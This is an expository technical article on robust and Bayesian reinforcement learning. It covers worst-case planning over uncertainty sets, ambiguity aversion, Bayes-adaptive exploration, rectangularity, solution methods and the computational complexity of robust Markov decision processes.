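# Robust, Ambiguity-Averse and Pessimistic Reinforcement Learning

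## Planning with a model that may be wrong

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents which learn to act in ways that earn more reward. Many of these agents plan by using a model of their environment to predict what each action leads to, then searching for the course of action with the highest predicted reward. The model comes from limited observation, so parts of it are wrong. The search makes these errors more harmful because it is more likely to choose actions whose value the model overstates.

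Robust, ambiguity-averse and pessimistic reinforcement learning are overlapping families of methods that allow for such errors. Some agents plan for the worst model in a set of plausible ones. Others lower their estimate of an action's value when they have little data about it. Bayesian agents average over many models and give more weight to those that fit the evidence better. The underlying ideas go back to mid-twentieth-century statistics and economics. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) describe the robust version of the standard planning model as an active research area since the mid-2000s.

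### The standard planning model

That standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which operations researchers first used in the late 1940s and 1950s for problems such as managing inventory. In each period, the environment is in some state s and the agent picks an action a. The environment then moves to state s′ with probability P(s, a, s′), and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The table P of these probabilities is called the transition kernel. A policy π is a rule for picking actions, and it may use the whole history or pick at random.

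The usual measure of a policy is its expected discounted return:

R(π, P) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards in successive periods, and the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten periods away counts for about 0.35 of its face value. The value function v(s) is the return that the agent can expect if it starts in state s. For the best policy it satisfies the Bellman equation:

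v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The sum runs over next states s′. The value of a state is the highest expected sum of the next reward and the discounted value of the next state that any action can give. An agent can solve the equation by starting with any guess for v, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives an optimal policy. This policy needs no memory or randomness, and it is optimal from every starting state.

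All of this takes P as given. Grand-Clément gives a three-state example in which an error in P matters a good deal. From the starting state, the first action leads to a good state with probability p and to a bad one otherwise, and the second action has these probabilities reversed. The good state gives a reward of 1, the bad state gives 0, and both lead back to the start. Suppose the agent estimates p at 0.6 when it is really 0.4, and γ is 0.9. The agent picks the first action and expects a return of 2.84, but gets 1.89 on average. The second action would have given 2.84.

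### Chance, ignorance and change

An agent's return can fall short of expectations for two reasons, which *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) ties to separate experiments. If the agent runs the same policy many times in a known model, its returns vary because transitions and rewards are random. This is internal variance. If someone instead collects many fresh datasets, estimates a model from each, and computes the policy's expected return in each model, the spread of those expected returns is parametric variance. It measures ignorance of which model is true. Later work mostly calls the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

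Whether luck or model error matters depends on who is deciding. Mannor and colleagues had records from a mail-order firm that had to decide whether to send a catalog to each of its roughly 1.72 million customers. Luck averages out across so many customers, leaving only the error in the model. They split the records into segments and estimated the value of the firm's mailing policy from each. The overall estimate was $5.88. The estimates had a standard deviation of $0.35 with 0.66 million transactions per segment and $0.16 with 16.26 million. In theory, about 25 times the data should cut sampling error fivefold, but the standard deviation only roughly halved. The segments may have had real differences, or there may have been too few large ones to measure the spread well.

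More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Young (2026) proved with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. The common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data removes, used in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023), is therefore too loose. In the example, a hidden fair coin has landed heads or tails. All the training data come from one region, where the labels are random whatever the coin shows. In a second region, the label is the coin's face. An agent that must predict a label in the second region learns nothing from samples in the first, however many it collects, but a single sample from the second region would settle the question. If a small share η of the data came from the second region, the agent's uncertainty would shrink, but the number of samples needed would be proportional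 to 1/η.

Young therefore distinguishes ignorance that more of the same data would remove from ignorance that only data from elsewhere would remove. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) similarly argues that uncertainty is reducible only relative to a stated resource, and adds that more data may make an overconfident model less certain while bringing it closer to the truth. For planning, this means that if an agent learns from records of an old policy that never tried some action, more records of that policy will not reduce its ignorance about the action.

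A model can also be wrong because the environment changes after the data were collected. A car's model of tyre grip may be exact after a million dry-weather drives and still be wrong on ice, and no amount of data from before the change can correct it. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this case by using a set of possible models to represent perturbations that the agent meets after training. The same mathematics applies to sampling error, but a set that covers sampling error should shrink as data accumulate, while one that covers future change should not. The size of the second set has to come from a judgement about what could change.

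### Worst case or average

The simplest response to all this is to ignore it: estimate the single most plausible kernel, the nominal model, and maximize the return in it. The robust alternative begins with an uncertainty set 𝒫, which contains every kernel the agent treats as possible. One way to build it is to allow each estimated probability to be off by up to some margin, with a wider margin for transitions that the data rarely contain. The agent then solves

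max over π of min over P in 𝒫 of R(π, P)

The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) presents this as a game against an imagined opponent, Nature, who picks the kernel that hurts the agent most. In Grand-Clément's version, the agent commits to a policy first and Nature then fixes one kernel permanently. Other versions let Nature choose again at every step, which suits an environment that keeps changing. The difficulty of computing the worst-case expected return depends largely on whether Nature chooses independently in each state, a property called rectangularity. If the true kernel is in the set, the policy's expected return is at least this worst-case value, but there is no such guarantee if the kernel is outside the set.

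A Bayesian agent starts instead from a prior, a probability distribution over kernels, and updates it on the data to get a posterior. It then solves

max over π of E[R(π, P)]

where the expectation runs over the posterior. For transition probabilities the update is mostly counting. The prior acts as a stock of imaginary observations, and the posterior mean for a transition is its imaginary plus its real count, divided by the total of both for that state and action. There are also objectives between these two, which score a policy by its return at a chosen percentile of the models or by its average over the worst fraction of them.

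### Why anyone would prefer the worst case

Standard decision theory recommends averaging over a posterior, so the worst-case rule needs some defence, and one comes from economics. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls; the other holds red and black in an unknown ratio. A bet pays $100 if the drawn ball has the right colour. Most people Ellsberg asked did not care which colour they bet on, but preferred the known urn both for a bet on red and for a bet on black. No probabilities fit these choices, because red and black in the unknown urn would each need a chance below one half, and the two chances must sum to one. This preference for known over unknown probabilities is called ambiguity aversion.

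*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a rule that does fit the choices. A person with too little information to form a single prior holds a set of them, calculates the expected utility of each bet under every prior in the set, and ranks each bet by its lowest expected utility. If the set for the unknown urn includes one prior that makes red unlikely and another that makes black unlikely, both bets on that urn get a low value.

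Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms about preferences, two of which are the most important. Certainty-independence requires that a preference between two bets survive when both are mixed with the same sure thing. Uncertainty aversion requires that someone indifferent between two bets like a mixture of them at least as much, because mixing can hedge. For example, a half-and-half mixture of bets on "red" and "black" from the unknown urn wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains. These two axioms and some routine conditions hold exactly when the person ranks bets by their minimum expected utility over some closed, convex set of priors.

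The set in this theorem is derived from a person's preferences, and two people with the same evidence may have different sets. But in a robust MDP, a designer specifies the set. Gilboa and Schmeidler also offer a second reading, the one that applies to robust planning, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. On that reading, their axioms support the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald defended in a 1950 book as reasonable when no prior is known.

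None of this evidence shows that an agent ought to be ambiguity-averse. Ellsberg tallied informal answers, and a small minority of people preferred the unknown urn. He also mentions the decision theorist Howard Raiffa's view that people who avoid the unknown urn need more practice with the standard axioms.

### Six successes in ten

A single decision can show how the rules differ. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A risky action gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. Its probability of success, p, is unknown, but it has succeeded in 6 of 10 trials.

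An agent that trusts the nominal estimate values the risky action at 0.6 and takes it. A worst-case agent whose uncertainty set is the interval from 0.4 to 0.8 values it at 0.4 and takes the safe action. A Bayesian agent with a uniform prior, which is equivalent to adding one success and one failure to the data, values the risky action at (6 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 7/12, or about 0.583. It takes the risky action even though its posterior probability that p is below one half is 27%.

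Each answer depends on an input that the ten trials do not supply. The worst-case agent's choice depends on the width of the interval. The interval used here corresponds to roughly 80% confidence; a 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.9, and the agent would take the risk only if the lower end rose above 0.5. The Bayesian agent needs a prior, and one equivalent to one imaginary success and three imaginary failures would lower its estimate to 7/14, making the risky action exactly as good as the safe one.

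If the interval represents sampling error, the disagreement is temporary. The interval's width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of trials, so after 24 successes in 40 trials it would run from 0.5 to 0.7. With any more data at that success rate, the worst-case agent would also take the risk. If the interval instead represents possible future changes in the success rate, more trials would not narrow it.

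*Objective and Subjective Rationality* counts one option as objectively at least as good as another only if its expected utility is at least as high under every prior in the set. Here the risky action has the higher expected utility when p is above 0.5 and the lower when p is below 0.5, so neither action is objectively at least as good as the other. The evidence alone therefore doesn't settle the choice, but the worst-case rule does, by comparing each action's minimum expected utility over the set.

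### When the choice repeats

Suppose now that the agent faces the choice repeatedly and sees the outcome of each risky action. The safe action gives no information about p. For the Bayesian agent, the risky action now also has value because its outcome can improve later choices.

The effect appears when the safe payment is raised to 0.59. In a single round the Bayesian agent plays safe, because the risky action's expected payment is only 0.583. With two rounds, playing safe twice brings 1.18. If the agent tries the risky action first and succeeds, its estimate rises to 8/13, about 0.615, and it continues with the risky action. If it fails, its estimate falls to 7/13, about 0.538, and it switches to safe. The expected total from trying the risky action first is 1.188, so the agent accepts a slightly lower expected payment in the first round for what it may learn.

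The general form of this reasoning is the Bayes-adaptive MDP, which the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) attributes to work by Duff in 2002. It makes the agent's belief part of the state. In the example, the belief is a pair of counts, and each outcome increases one of them by one. The rule for updating beliefs is known even though p is not, so the enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP with an ordinary Bellman equation, and its solution explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under the prior. *Knowledge is reward* (2021) points out that standard learning algorithms then apply, with a value function that depends on both the belief and the state. The drawback is that the number of possible beliefs grows quickly with the number of states, actions and observations.

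Keeping the full posterior matters even when the agent has no decisions left to make. If a prize requires two risky successes in a row, an agent that replaces its posterior with the average model calculates the chance of winning as (7/12)², or 0.340. The correct chance, averaged over the posterior, is 0.359, because a first success is evidence that the success probability p is high.

*Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) notes that a Bayes-adaptive policy cannot expect to do better than an agent that knows the true model. With the safe payment back at 0.5, an agent that knew p would earn 0.607 per round on average over the posterior, and one that always takes the risk would earn 0.583, so learning can add at most 0.024 per round on average.

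By contrast, the worst-case agent never tries the risky action when it plans over T rounds with the same fixed interval, counts all rounds equally, and can base its policy on everything it observes. If p is 0.4, each risky attempt earns 0.1 less on average than playing safe, so the agent's expected total is 0.5T minus 0.1 times the expected number of attempts. Any policy that ever tries the risky action therefore has a lower worst case than one that never does. A longer horizon does not help, because the risky action is worse in every round when p is 0.4. The agent never collects the thirty further trials that might have changed its choice. If p is really 0.8, it earns 0.3 less per round on average than it would by taking the risky action.

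## Solving for the worst case when each state's uncertainty is independent

An agent that plans for the worst kernel in an uncertainty set has to find the worst kernel for each policy, then choose the policy that does best under its own worst kernel. Grand-Clément proves that for general sets, even finding the worst kernel for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so an efficient method for all cases is very unlikely to exist. Most of the difficulty goes away when the transition probabilities in one state don't restrict those in another.

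An uncertainty set 𝒫 is s-rectangular if it is a product of separate sets 𝒫ₛ, one for each state. An element of 𝒫ₛ lists the next-state probabilities of every action available in s. If 𝒫 is s-rectangular, it contains every kernel that copies one member of 𝒫 in some states and another member in the rest. An sa-rectangular set is a product of sets 𝒫ₛₐ, one for each state-action pair, so Nature can also choose separately for each action. Every sa-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse is false. Grand-Clément traces the sa-rectangular model to Iyengar (2005) and to Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), and the name "s-rectangular" to Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013).

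In the three-state example from the previous section, one action leads to the good state with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If p can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, the uncertainty set is s-rectangular, because p affects only transitions from the starting state. It is not sa-rectangular, because p fixes the probabilities for both actions. In an sa-rectangular version, Nature could give both actions a 0.4 chance of reaching the good state.

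The choice between sa-rectangular and s-rectangular sets depends on where the uncertainty comes from. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) defends sa-rectangular sets by arguing that each state-action pair often has its own samples, and so its own estimation error. If a common cause affects all the actions in a state, an s-rectangular set fits better. If one cause affects many states, such as ice on every road, neither kind of set fits.

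### Nature's own planning problem

Suppose the agent follows a fixed stationary policy π, which depends only on the current state and picks action a in state s with probability π(s, a). Nature then has its own planning problem, which is to choose an element of 𝒫ₛ in each state so that the agent's discounted total reward is as low as possible. Each choice determines the agent's expected reward in that state and the probability of each next state.

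For a fixed policy π, nature's problem is an ordinary MDP with the same states. Nature's actions in state s are the elements of 𝒫ₛ, and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. If nature chooses P, the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′), where a ranges over the agent's actions. This construction requires rectangularity because the decision maker in an MDP can combine any action in one state with any action in another.

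What is true of ordinary MDPs then carries over, provided that 𝒫 is compact (closed and bounded). The worst-case value of π satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum where the usual one has a maximum:

v(s) = min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The sum runs over actions a and next states s′. Nature, like any MDP planner, has an optimal policy that needs no memory or randomness. This policy is one fixed kernel, which is worst from every starting state. Against a stationary policy, Nature therefore gains nothing by changing the kernel between steps.

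### The robust Bellman operator

The agent's own problem adds a maximum on the outside. The robust Bellman operator T takes any guess v at the values of the states and returns a new one:

(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over P in 𝒫ₛ of Σ π(s, a) P(s, a, s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

The maximum runs over probability distributions on the actions, so the agent may randomize.

Like the ordinary Bellman operator, T is a contraction. If two guesses v and w differ by at most d in every state, then Tv and Tw differ by at most γd. For any fixed π(s) and P, the sum contains γ times an average of next-state values, so replacing v with w changes it by at most γd. The minimum over P therefore changes by at most γd, and so does the maximum of those minima over π(s). So exactly one v* satisfies Tv* = v*, and applying T repeatedly leads to v* from any start.

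Robust value iteration does this. After t passes, the largest error is at most γᵗ times the original, so at γ = 0.9, 66 passes are enough to cut the error a thousandfold. The agent can stop when a pass changes no value by more than ε(1 − γ), because the guess before that pass was already within ε of v*. A policy that attains the maximum for such a guess has a worst-case value within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best possible, which is 18ε at γ = 0.9.

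In robust policy iteration, the agent computes the worst-case value of its current policy by solving Nature's MDP, then picks in each state an action distribution that attains the maximum in T for those values. It repeats these two steps until the policy stops changing. Each round multiplies the error by at most γ, but takes more computation than a pass of value iteration because it requires solving a complete MDP.

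### Why the order of moves does not matter

The contraction argument never used rectangularity. T has a fixed point for any compact set, but without rectangularity that fixed point need not be the worst-case return of any policy. Grand-Clément's main theorem says when it is. If 𝒫 is compact, convex and s-rectangular, then

max over π of min over P of R(π, P) = min over P of max over π of R(π, P)

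where both maxima run over stationary policies. Any stationary policy that attains the maximum in Tv* in every state is then optimal from every start, even in competition with policies that remember the whole history. Convexity means that the set contains every weighted average of two of its kernels.

The left side can never exceed the right, since whoever moves second knows the other's choice. Equality is harder to see, because standard minimax theorems require a payoff that is well behaved in each side's choice, for example linear. The return is not, because changing the policy in one state alters how often the agent visits all the others. The proof therefore works on one state and one step at a time. With v held fixed, the sum inside T is linear in π(s) and linear in P, so a minimax theorem applies. Rectangularity then allows the one-state solutions to be joined into a single policy π*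 and a single kernel P*.

π* and P* form an equilibrium, meaning that P* is a worst kernel for π* and π* is an ordinary optimal policy for an agent that believes P*. Robust planning is still not equivalent to ordinary planning with the pessimistic model P*, because several policies can be optimal for P*, and some of them may do very badly under other kernels in the set.

For some s-rectangular sets that are not convex, a policy that uses its history can guarantee a higher return than any stationary policy. Value iteration still finds the best stationary policy for these sets, but not the best policy overall.

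This theory closely resembles that of stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. In a stochastic game, two players jointly steer a system through a series of states. Satia and Lave pointed out the resemblance in 1973, in what Grand-Clément identifies as the first paper on robust MDPs. An sa-rectangular problem corresponds to a game with alternating turns, in which Nature sees the agent's action before picking the next-state probabilities. In an s-rectangular problem, the two move simultaneously, so Nature may know the probability of each action but not which one the agent will take.

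Players in a stochastic game see each other's past moves, but the agent in a robust MDP sees only states and its own actions, so the two models do not match exactly. The difference does not matter for discounted returns with convex compact uncertainty sets, because both sides then have optimal stationary strategies. It can matter for long-run average reward, where some of the strongest theorems about games do not transfer directly to s-rectangular problems.

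### When the agent has to randomize

For an sa-rectangular set, Nature can minimize separately for each action, and the operator simplifies to

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′) [r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′)]

Each action now has its own worst-case value. An average of these values cannot exceed the largest, so randomizing gains nothing and some deterministic policy is optimal. Convexity is also unnecessary here, because the worst-case model for each action doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take it.

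With an s-rectangular set, randomizing can improve the worst-case return. In the three-state example with p between 0.4 and 0.6, an agent that always takes the same action is guaranteed an expected return of only 1.89. If it flips a fair coin each time, it reaches the good state with probability one half whatever p is, and its expected return is 2.37. This is the same hedge as mixing bets on red and black from Ellsberg's unknown urn. In the sa-rectangular version, Nature sets both success probabilities to 0.4, so randomizing does not improve the worst-case return.

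Grand-Clément also has a two-state example in which the best mixture is less simple. From the starting state, one action reaches a goal with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. If the agent misses, it stays where it is and earns nothing. At the goal it earns 1 in every period, and it earns an extra 1 on arrival if it took the second action. The discount factor is ½, and p may be anything from 0 to 1.

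Let x be the probability that the agent takes the first action. If p = 1, its expected return is 2x/(1 + x). If p = 0, the return is 4(1 − x)/(2 − x). Every other p gives a return between these two, so the worst case is the smaller of them. The return for p = 1 rises with x and the return for p = 0 falls, so the worst case is best when they are equal. They are equal when x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The agent's expected return is then about 0.845 for every p, while each deterministic policy has a worst case of zero.

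The order of moves makes no difference here. If Nature had to announce p first, it would also choose √3 − 1, and an agent that knew this could earn 0.845 with either action. But an ordinary planner that took the announced p as fact might always use the first action instead of the mixture that protects the agent, and would then earn nothing if p were really 0.

The example also shows how an overly loose set lowers what a policy can guarantee. If Nature could choose the two success probabilities separately, it would set both to zero, and no policy could guarantee anything. Knowing that one of the actions must work whenever the other fails raises the guarantee from zero to 0.845, but an sa-rectangular set cannot represent that constraint.

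### Solving Nature's one-step problem

Each pass of value iteration requires solving the inner minimization for every state and action. In the sa-rectangular case, let u(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) be the total value of landing in s′, and let p̂ be the nominal distribution. Nature chooses the distribution p, within some maximum distance of p̂, that minimizes the expected value Σ p(s′) u(s′). Below, we take the maximum distance as given and describe how the choice of distance measure changes the answer.

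Suppose there are three next states with values 10, 4 and 0 and estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The nominal expectation is 6.2. An L1 ball of radius 0.4 contains every distribution whose absolute differences from the estimates sum to at most 0.4. Moving probability between states lowers one probability and raises another by the same amount, so Nature can move at most 0.2 in total. Nature lowers the expectation most by moving this 0.2 from the best state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expectation falls to 4.2. With a large enough radius, Nature would move all of the best state's probability and then move some from the next best.

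An L∞ ball instead limits the change in each probability. Asadi and colleagues describe a method that also sorts the states by value, then moves probability from the high-value states to the low-value ones until it reaches the limits. For n possible next states, the number of steps is proportional to n log n, far fewer than a general linear-programming solver needs. With a limit of 0.1 on each probability, the expectation in the example falls to 5.2.

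For both of these balls, one distribution is worst for all sets of values that rank the next states the same way, so Nature needs only the ranking. Zhong and Ye (2026) call this property order compatibility in *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Other distances lack it, and for them it helps to solve the dual of Nature's problem. The original problem has one unknown for each next state. The dual penalizes distance from p̂, and solving it means finding the penalty weight that gives the highest lower bound on the expectation. For the distances below, that bound equals Nature's minimum.

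The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of p from p̂ is Σ p(s′) log[p(s′)/p̂(s′)]. If Nature must keep it below ρ, the lowest expectation is

max over λ > 0 of −λ log Σ p̂(s′) exp(−u(s′)/λ) − λρ

This leaves a search over the single number λ. Each state's worst-case probability is its estimated probability times exp(−u(s′)/λ), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. This shifts probability smoothly towards bad states. With ρ = 0.1, the example's probabilities become about 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, and the expectation falls to 4.37. The middle state also gains probability, unlike in the L1 ball.

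The chi-squared divergence is Σ [p(s′) − p̂(s′)]²/p̂(s′). Its dual is a search over a cap c. Let u_c(s′) be the smaller of u(s′) and c. Then the lowest expectation is

max over c of E[u_c] − √(ρ Var[u_c])

with the mean and variance taken under p̂. For small ρ the cap has no effect, and the worst case is simply the nominal mean minus √ρ standard deviations. In the example the standard deviation is 4.04, so ρ = 0.25 lowers the expectation by 2.02, to 4.18. A robust agent with such a set therefore acts like one that subtracts a penalty for variation in the value of the next state.

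The Wasserstein distance measures the cost of moving probability, where the designer sets a cost c(i, j) for moving one unit from state i to state j. With a total budget of ρ, the dual is

max over λ ≥ 0 of Σ p̂(i) min over j of [u(j) + λ c(i, j)] − λρ

Suppose the three states lie in a row, one unit apart, and each unit of probability moved uses an amount of the budget equal to the distance it travels. With a budget of 0.2, Nature does the most harm by moving 0.2 of probability from the best state to the middle one, which lowers the expectation to 5.0. Moving it to the worst state would do more harm per unit of probability but use twice as much of the budget.

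These distances differ most in how they treat transitions that the data never recorded. Under KL or chi-squared, a next state with an estimated probability of zero keeps probability zero, however large the radius. An L1 ball lets Nature give that state positive probability. If the example had a fourth state with a value of −100 and an estimated probability of zero, Nature could move 0.2 of the probability there and lower the expectation to −15.8. A Wasserstein ball also allows the move, but it lets less probability move to a remote state than to a nearby one, so a nearby disaster affects the worst case more. The choice of distance can therefore determine whether an agent that has never seen a crash plans as if crashes were impossible or as if one could follow any action.

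### Two meanings of "distributionally robust"

The phrase "distributionally robust" causes confusion because it has two uses. In one, the distributions are over next states, and the agent guards against every kernel in a ball around the nominal one, which is an ordinary robust MDP. Zhong and Ye use the phrase in roughly this sense when they describe robust MDPs as distributionally robust optimization applied to sequential decisions.

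The other use is in the distributionally robust MDPs of Xu and Mannor (2012), where the kernel itself is random. The agent knows only that the kernel's distribution belongs to some set 𝒱, and it maximizes its expected return under the worst distribution in 𝒱. This appears to be a more general problem, since any robust MDP is a special case in which each distribution in 𝒱 puts all its weight on one kernel.

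Grand-Clément shows that the added generality disappears if Nature picks the distribution for each state separately and a new kernel, which the agent never observes, is drawn from the chosen distribution in every period. Because the kernel is redrawn each time, past transitions carry no information about the next one, and the probability of any sequence of states depends only on the average kernel. The problem is then equivalent to a robust MDP whose uncertainty set contains the average kernels of the distributions in 𝒱. This set is s-rectangular. If it is also compact and convex, the main theorem applies and a stationary policy is optimal, whether Nature must keep to one distribution or may change it over time.

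Suppose the ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball of radius α around a sample of N estimated kernels. Each distribution in the ball reduces to an average of N kernels, each a shifted version of one estimate, with an average shift of at most α. By the triangle inequality, the averaged kernel lies within α of the mean of the estimates. An agent that guards against all kernels within α of that mean is therefore at least as cautious as one that guards against every distribution in the ball.

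The reduction fails when Nature draws the kernel once and keeps it, as in most problems of learning from data. Past transitions are then evidence about later ones, so the average kernel alone gives the wrong probabilities for sequences of transitions, such as the two risky successes in a row that earned the prize in the previous section. Even when the fixed kernel is one of only two, with known probabilities, finding the best policy is intractable in general.

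### How hard exact solutions are

Value iteration can get arbitrarily close to v* but may never reach it. How much computation an exact answer takes was largely an open question until 2026. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied the yes-or-no problem of whether some policy guarantees a worst-case return of at least κ. They considered uncertainty sets defined by linear inequalities, such as L1 and L∞ balls.

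For sa-rectangular sets, the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. A deterministic policy serves as evidence for a "yes", and Suilen and Pérez show that a linear program of moderate size computes its worst-case return. This approach fails for s-rectangular sets because the only optimal policy may use irrational probabilities such as √3 − 1. For these sets, they prove only that the problem is in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and is probably much larger.

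Suilen and Pérez also give a reason to doubt that anyone will soon find a fast algorithm for all sa-rectangular problems. In a parity game, two players push a token around a graph forever, and the winner depends on whether a certain number that keeps recurring is odd or even. Zhong and Ye still describe the famous question of whether an algorithm can always find the winner in polynomial time as open. Suilen and Pérez show how to translate any parity game into a robust MDP, so a polynomial-time algorithm for robust MDPs would settle that question.

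The translation relies on discount factors that may be very close to 1. The problem is much easier if γ is fixed in advance, by an argument that Zhong and Ye adapt from ordinary MDPs. For a policy that is not yet optimal, let g be the largest loss that any of its actions causes relative to the best action in the same state, with both valued by v*. The policy's worst-case value is then within g/(1 − γ) of the optimum. After T more rounds of policy iteration, where T is the smallest whole number for which γᵀ is below (1 − γ)/2, the error is less than g/2. Any policy that used the action with loss g would have an error of at least g, so no later policy uses it.

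Policy iteration therefore permanently eliminates at least one action every T rounds. T is 29 at γ = 0.9 and 528 at γ = 0.99. With 100 states and five actions in each, at most 400 actions can be eliminated, so policy iteration needs at most 11,600 rounds at γ = 0.9 and about 211,000 at γ = 0.99. These upper limits show how the guarantee weakens as the agent looks further ahead.

Combined with the linear program for worst-case returns, this makes robust policy iteration a polynomial-time algorithm at any fixed γ. However, the known bounds on the time to solve the linear program grow with the number of digits in the probabilities. A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this because its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of states, actions and constraints.

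Asadi and colleagues proved that robust policy iteration is strongly polynomial for sa-rectangular L∞ sets at a fixed discount factor. A 2021 paper by Behzadian and colleagues had claimed a polynomial bound for L∞ sets from a known result about turn-based games, but Asadi and colleagues explain why that result does not establish the bound. The translation into a game applies only to sa-rectangular sets, and it gives Nature one move for each corner of the uncertainty set. An L∞ set can have exponentially many corners, so counting eliminated moves does not give a polynomial bound. Asadi and colleagues instead track the transfers of probability between states that Nature makes as it improves its reply, and show that the sizes of their effects can fall into only a limited number of ranges.

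Asadi and colleagues also proved a strongly polynomial bound for L1 sets. Zhong and Ye improved the bounds for both L1 and L∞ sets. They also proved new bounds for Wasserstein sets, interval sets (which give each probability its own lower and upper limit), and weighted L1 sets (which count changes to some probabilities more heavily than changes to others). They wrote the whole robust problem as a single linear program without approximation, which earlier attempts had not done. Their program contains a copy of every round of policy iteration, and its objective weights the rounds so unequally that any solver must in effect complete them in order. The program's size stays polynomial when the discount factor is fixed.

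Two limits remain even then. If uncertainty sets can be defined by arbitrary linear inequalities and rewards can be uncertain, a robust MDP with one state and one action can encode any linear program. A strongly polynomial algorithm for all such robust MDPs would therefore also solve linear programs in strongly polynomial time, and whether that is possible is another long-standing open problem. For s-rectangular sets, the solution may be irrational, so in general no linear program with rational coefficients can compute the optimal policy exactly.

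## Why linked uncertainty is hard to plan against

When a doctor plans treatment with a drug of unknown potency, that one unknown affects the transition probabilities at every stage of the disease. Unknown floor friction has the same effect on a walking robot's transitions. A rectangular uncertainty set treats the stages as unrelated, so Nature can make the drug weak at one stage and strong at another. A set that keeps the link may give a better guarantee, but the agent can no longer look for the worst kernel one state at a time.

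### The best policy can depend on the starting distribution

Grand-Clément gives an example in which an agent acts only once, in state A or state B. The expected rewards in both states depend on the same unknown number p, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. In A, the agent's better action has an expected reward of 1 − p. In B, a safe action gives a reward of 0 and a risky one gives 2p − 1 on average.

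An agent that is certain to start in B should play safe, because the risky action would earn −1 if p were 0. If a fair coin decides whether the agent starts in A or B, always playing safe in B gives an expected reward of (1 − p)/2, which is 0 in the worst case. Always taking the risk in B gives p/2, which is also 0 in the worst case. But taking the risk half the time gives ¼ whatever p is, because a higher p lowers the agent's expected reward in A by as much as it raises it in B.

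If the agent were certain to start in B, that mixture would be a mistake, with a worst case of −½. So, unlike with convex, compact s-rectangular sets, no single policy is best for every starting distribution. This conflict arises only when the start is random. When the start is known, a single policy that remembers the first state can follow the best plan for each start.

A designer could ignore the link and let p take different values in A and B. Nature would then set p to 1 in A and 0 in B, and the best guarantee for the random start would fall from ¼ to 0.

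### Evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard

In *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Ou and Bi (2024) credit the hardness proofs for general uncertainty sets to Bagnell and colleagues (2001) and Wiesemann and colleagues (2013). Grand-Clément adapts a shorter proof by Goh and colleagues (2018), which uses Hamiltonian cycles. A Hamiltonian cycle in a directed graph is a route that follows the arrows, visits every vertex exactly once and returns to its start. Deciding whether a graph has one is NP-hard.

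The proof turns each of the graph's n vertices into a state with only one action, so the agent has no decisions to make. It starts in state s₀ and earns 1 whenever it is there and 0 elsewhere. Nature may choose any transition probabilities that meet two conditions. Transitions must follow the graph's arrows, and for each state, the probabilities of entering it from all the states must sum to 1. The second condition links the states, because if one state sends the agent to s₀ for certain, no other state can send it there.

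Nature tries to keep the agent away from s₀. If τ is the random time between consecutive visits to s₀, the agent's expected return is 1/(1 − E[γ^τ]). The second condition makes the agent spend equal time, in the long run, in every state it can reach from s₀. The average of τ therefore equals the number of those states, which is at most n. Since γ^τ is a convex function of τ, its average is at least γⁿ, with equality only if τ is always n. The return is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), which is about 2.91 for four states and γ = 0.9.

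If the graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, Nature can send the agent around it and reach this bound. Conversely, suppose that some kernel reaches the bound. It may be random, but a theorem by Birkhoff shows that it is a weighted average of deterministic kernels that meet the same conditions. Each of these divides the states into separate loops. If the loop through s₀ in any of them had fewer than n states, the agent would sometimes follow it and return early. But τ is always n, so the loop must contain every state and is therefore a Hamiltonian cycle. An algorithm that could determine whether the worst-case return is as low as 1/(1 − γⁿ) would therefore also determine whether the graph has such a cycle.

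The result matters in practice because people often want to evaluate policies that already exist. Goh and colleagues, for example, compared the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer. But the proof relies on a set with many linked unknowns. If friction is the only unknown, a program can evaluate a fixed policy at closely spaced friction values and take the lowest result.

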